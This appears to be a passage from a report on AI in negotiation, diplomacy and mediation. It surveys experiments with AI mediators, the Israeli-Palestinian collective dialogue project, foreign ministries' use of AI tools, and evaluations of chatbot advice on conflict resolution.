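The differences in how often talks failed could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The figures are consistent with anything from about 25 fewer failures per 100 disputes than with no mediator to about 11 more. The AI suggested far more trade-offs than the human mediators. It may also have produced better deals where the two sides' priorities differed most, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

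The strongest finding is that the seller's negative emotion fell after a message from the AI mediator, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators had no significant effect. GPT-4.1 scored negative emotion by adding up anger, fear and sadness. However, when people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's on anger (0.58) but hardly at all on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the AI and human mediators did not differ significantly.

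GPT-4o always played the buyer, so the experiment did not test whether the AI mediator would calm two angry people. Mediation was also easier than usual because the mediator was shown both sides' priorities. Sellers had little reason to misstate theirs, because their bonus depended on the priorities they had declared.

#### Tests on real cases

*AI can now resolve commercial disputes* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2025) describes a test in which a model was given the files of 12 anonymised disputes. After careful adjustment of the prompts, its proposed settlement was within 10% of the real one in every case. That margin can cover almost the whole bargaining range. In the earlier example of the machine, where any price between 80 and 100 suits both sides, a figure within 10% of a settlement at 90 could be anything from 81 to 99. Adjusting prompts on cases with known answers can also make a model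 look better than it would on new ones. The parties had reached their figures after months of negotiation and hours of mediation, so they might well have rejected the same number on the first day.

A much better test would compare real cases with and without AI. The AEA RCT Registry's *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation* describes a plan to do this with 5,000 loan disputes, mostly under $10,000. A computer would randomly choose half of the cases to receive an AI prediction, and the researchers would compare settlement rates, time spent on mediation and how much of the debt was collected. The last measure is especially useful because a borrower may agree to a settlement and then not pay it.

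Other work is at an earlier stage. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* reports that pilots by Dyspute.ai, which sells an AI mediation platform, were only beginning to produce data from real cases. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that prepares people to meet a mediator. Its two studies had only 38 and 22 participants, who rated their own preparation but never went on to the joint session.

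### Finding common ground during a war

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a wartime project that used AI to find points of agreement between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. More than 100 of them took part in online dialogues from April to July 2024, organised with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. Participants answered open questions and voted on each other's answers, and software estimated the votes they had no time to cast. The software then picked out answers with support on every side, and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed them into short statements. Native speakers checked the wording, representatives of each side reviewed it, and all the participants voted on the result.

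The process treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as separate groups. One of its main measures was a statement's lowest level of support in any group. If one text has 95% support in one group and 60% in another, while a second text has 75% in both, the first has the higher average but the second scores higher on this measure. The measure also keeps a large delegation from outvoting a small one, which makes it better suited to a conflict than a simple majority.

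The groups met separately, then held a joint dialogue with around 120 people. It produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first.

Konya and colleagues call their work a case study. They had no comparison group, so they can't show how much the AI contributed. Konya also works for Remesh, the company whose platform hosted the dialogues. At least one useful step came from people talking to each other. Israeli participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line. Israeli and Palestinian organisers worried that this red line would stop anyone from discussing the causes of the attack, and agreed that explaining why it happened was different from claiming it was right.

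The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform since 2020. Stephanie Williams, who led UN mediation in Libya, used them during ceasefire negotiations there. Mediators can use these dialogues to learn what many people outside the negotiations would support, but the parties still have to negotiate the agreement.

### Why delegations are harder to mediate than citizens

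Diplomats are bound by instructions, so unlike ordinary citizens, they cannot change their position just because a group statement persuades them. The change of view that Tessler and colleagues measured would have to happen among the people who write the instructions, who may never see the mediator's text.

Delegations also have stronger reasons than citizens to mislead the mediator. In the Habermas Machine's first drafts, minority opinions carried a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After participants critiqued the drafts, the weight rose to 0.36. This increase gives dissenters a fair hearing when participants are sincere, but a delegation that knew about it could object to every draft to gain influence, even when it was satisfied.

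Suppose again that A and B would each accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 rather than go to war. A tells the mediator that it needs at least 0.55, and B claims it can concede no more than 0.45. A mediator that believes them both will conclude that no deal is possible. More skilful drafting can't solve this problem, because what each side would really accept is private information.

It is also much easier to agree on a statement than on a treaty. The peacebuilders could support a demand for a ceasefire without specifying who would act first, how long the ceasefire would last or what would happen if someone broke it, but governments would have to settle these questions. A system that selects text for broad approval could even favour wording that each side reads differently, such as the reference to "the front line" without a map in the earlier ceasefire example.

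*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by the Habermas Machine's developers, gives AI the more limited role of helping people find common ground in preparation for negotiation. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. An AI mediator could help two delegations agree on an agenda, a description of the dispute or a list of open points. Mistakes at that stage are easier to correct than mistakes in a signed treaty.

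### What ministries and envoys do with AI

Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy for investment and economic cooperation, has described how a negotiator might use AI to draft for one side. The Russian news agency Prime reported his remarks of 27 November in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* ("AI helps prepare for international negotiations, Dmitriev said", 2026). He said a negotiator can give a model some data, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the answer. He named no agreement drafted this way and gave no evidence that the method had led to better terms.

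Each request for a more favourable text moves the draft further towards the side that asks. If A's first draft gives A 0.5 and each revision adds 0.06, the first revision is still acceptable to B at 0.56, but the second, at 0.62, is worse for B than war. The model can't detect this without good information about B's limit. An ambitious draft can still work as an opening offer, as it did for o3 in the bargaining experiments, if the negotiator is ready to retreat from it. A useful next request would be for a list of the clauses the other side is most likely to reject, with reasons.

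#### The United States

The May–June issue of The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' professional association, describes everyday use in detail. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built ten tools, including chatbots for negotiation training. One officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, summarise diplomatic cables and draft strategic recommendations, which reduced several days of work to an afternoon. This is close to using AI as an advisor, but Kruchoski reports only the time saved, not the quality of the recommendations.

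Kruchoski, a former State Department official who now works for a consulting firm, writes that the tools are not for high-stakes use. He also warns in The Foreign Service Journal that staff turn to personal devices and consumer accounts when official tools don't meet their needs. A ministry's rules about AI may therefore describe only part of how its diplomats use it.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which put $18.2 million into the State Department's AI tools, reports in *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* that a chat tool has reached 62,000 employees, and that users say it saves them two hours a week. But the fund projects total savings of nearly two million hours for 2026, which is less than 40 minutes a week for each of those employees. The two-hour figure may come only from regular users, or people may overestimate how much time they save. Kruchoski notes that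 bureaucracies tend to fill saved time with more reporting, so it may not go into diplomacy.

Even good AI analysis may not lead to action. Mahvash Siddiqui recalls in The Foreign Service Journal that her State Department team used AI in early 2021 to map disinformation aimed at Afghanistan. She says the team found an 800% surge in coordinated messages spread by Iranian, Russian and Chinese actors, but institutional resistance prevented the response it proposed.

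The US Agency for International Development (USAID) planned a year-long test of AI tools for its communications staff, starting in October 2024. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the test stopped after four months when the government dismantled the agency, so USAID staff never evaluated the long-term effects.

#### Britain and other countries

The British government describes a narrower role for AI. In *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, a written answer to Parliament from April, the foreign office minister Malhotra (2026) said that staff routinely use AI for administration, research and arranging information into templates, but not to draft policy advice. Malhotra's earlier answer, from September 2025, also listed translation, document classification and data analysis. Using AI for research can still affect policy advice, because an official who writes every word of a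 recommendation may depend on an AI summary that left something out.

Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, has a tool to help answer letters from the public. It looks up earlier replies and may suggest one, but staff prepare, approve and send every response.

The FCDO also commissioned one of the few evaluations of quality. *Exploring the Utility of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Tools* (Avis, 2026) reports a test of three kinds of AI tool on 19 research products for officials working on development and diplomacy. The tools showed promise in the early stages of research but were of limited use for complex questions. This finding is more useful to a ministry than another estimate of hours saved, because complex questions are common in negotiation.

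Some countries have built more specialised tools. Croatia's Bilateral Navigator combines economic, cultural, defence and other data on relations between 193 countries, or more than 18,500 pairs. It could show a small delegation which shared interests to raise with a country it knows little about. India's foreign ministry runs an online system for citizens who need help abroad, which has improved response times by more than 25%, according to internal reports. The Foreign Service Journal includes both in a survey of AI in diplomacy, but the Indian figure is for consular complaints, and much of the gain may come from putting the process online rather than from AI.

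The Chinese foreign ministry's internal use of AI is harder to document. *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), a notice from the ministry, reports that an official responsible for AI attended a conference in Xi'an in August. The notice concerns diplomacy about AI and is not evidence of how Chinese diplomats use AI in their own work.

### Mediators and peace negotiators

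Professional negotiators outside government began experimenting with AI early. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) describe a summer programme on AI that year for more than a hundred people who negotiate for humanitarian organisations, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Practitioners were then exploring AI without specialised tools. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) says that climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn in July 2025 to organise their priorities and identify shared positions. Small delegations could benefit considerably if such help let them present a common position, but the benefit depends on what they achieved in the talks that followed.

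The AI Negotiation Forum, an online meeting of practitioners and researchers, published a final report on its first session in January 2026 and is surveying negotiators before its second in January 2027. The survey's 30 questions cover everyday tasks, professional judgement and teamwork. The answers can show how negotiators use AI and what they think of it, but not whether it gets them better agreements, because negotiators may not know. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, satisfied customers could not tell that a weaker agent had cost them money.

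In *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds report on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Participants worried about trust, confidentiality and the danger that AI would misrepresent what a party had said. A mediator who passes on a wrong summary may lose both sides' confidence, even if the mistake is quickly corrected. The report recommends starting with a narrow tool for simulating scenarios, under the mediator's control, and building tests specifically for mediation.

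The Institute for Integrated Transitions, an organisation that works on conflict resolution, asked six chatbots for advice on real situations in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports an average score of 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. None of the chatbots reached the pass mark of 50. ChatGPT scored highest with 47.0, followed by Claude with 42.0 and Grok with 41.5. Every chatbot's score rose from the previous year except Gemini's, which fell.

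IFIT chose the scoring criteria and the pass mark, so the scores measure how well the advice meets IFIT's professional standards, not how often it would lead to peace. The result still matters because IFIT reports that local peacemakers increasingly use these chatbots as advisors. These peacemakers are less likely than foreign ministry staff to have colleagues who can check the answers.

Ministries could test whether AI helps their negotiators with a randomized trial like the one on small loans. They hold many routine negotiations over matters such as air routes, visas and customs procedures, and could give a random half of their teams access to an AI advisor. They could then compare how often the two groups reached agreement, how good the terms were and whether both countries kept to them. Peace talks are too rare and too important for such a trial.
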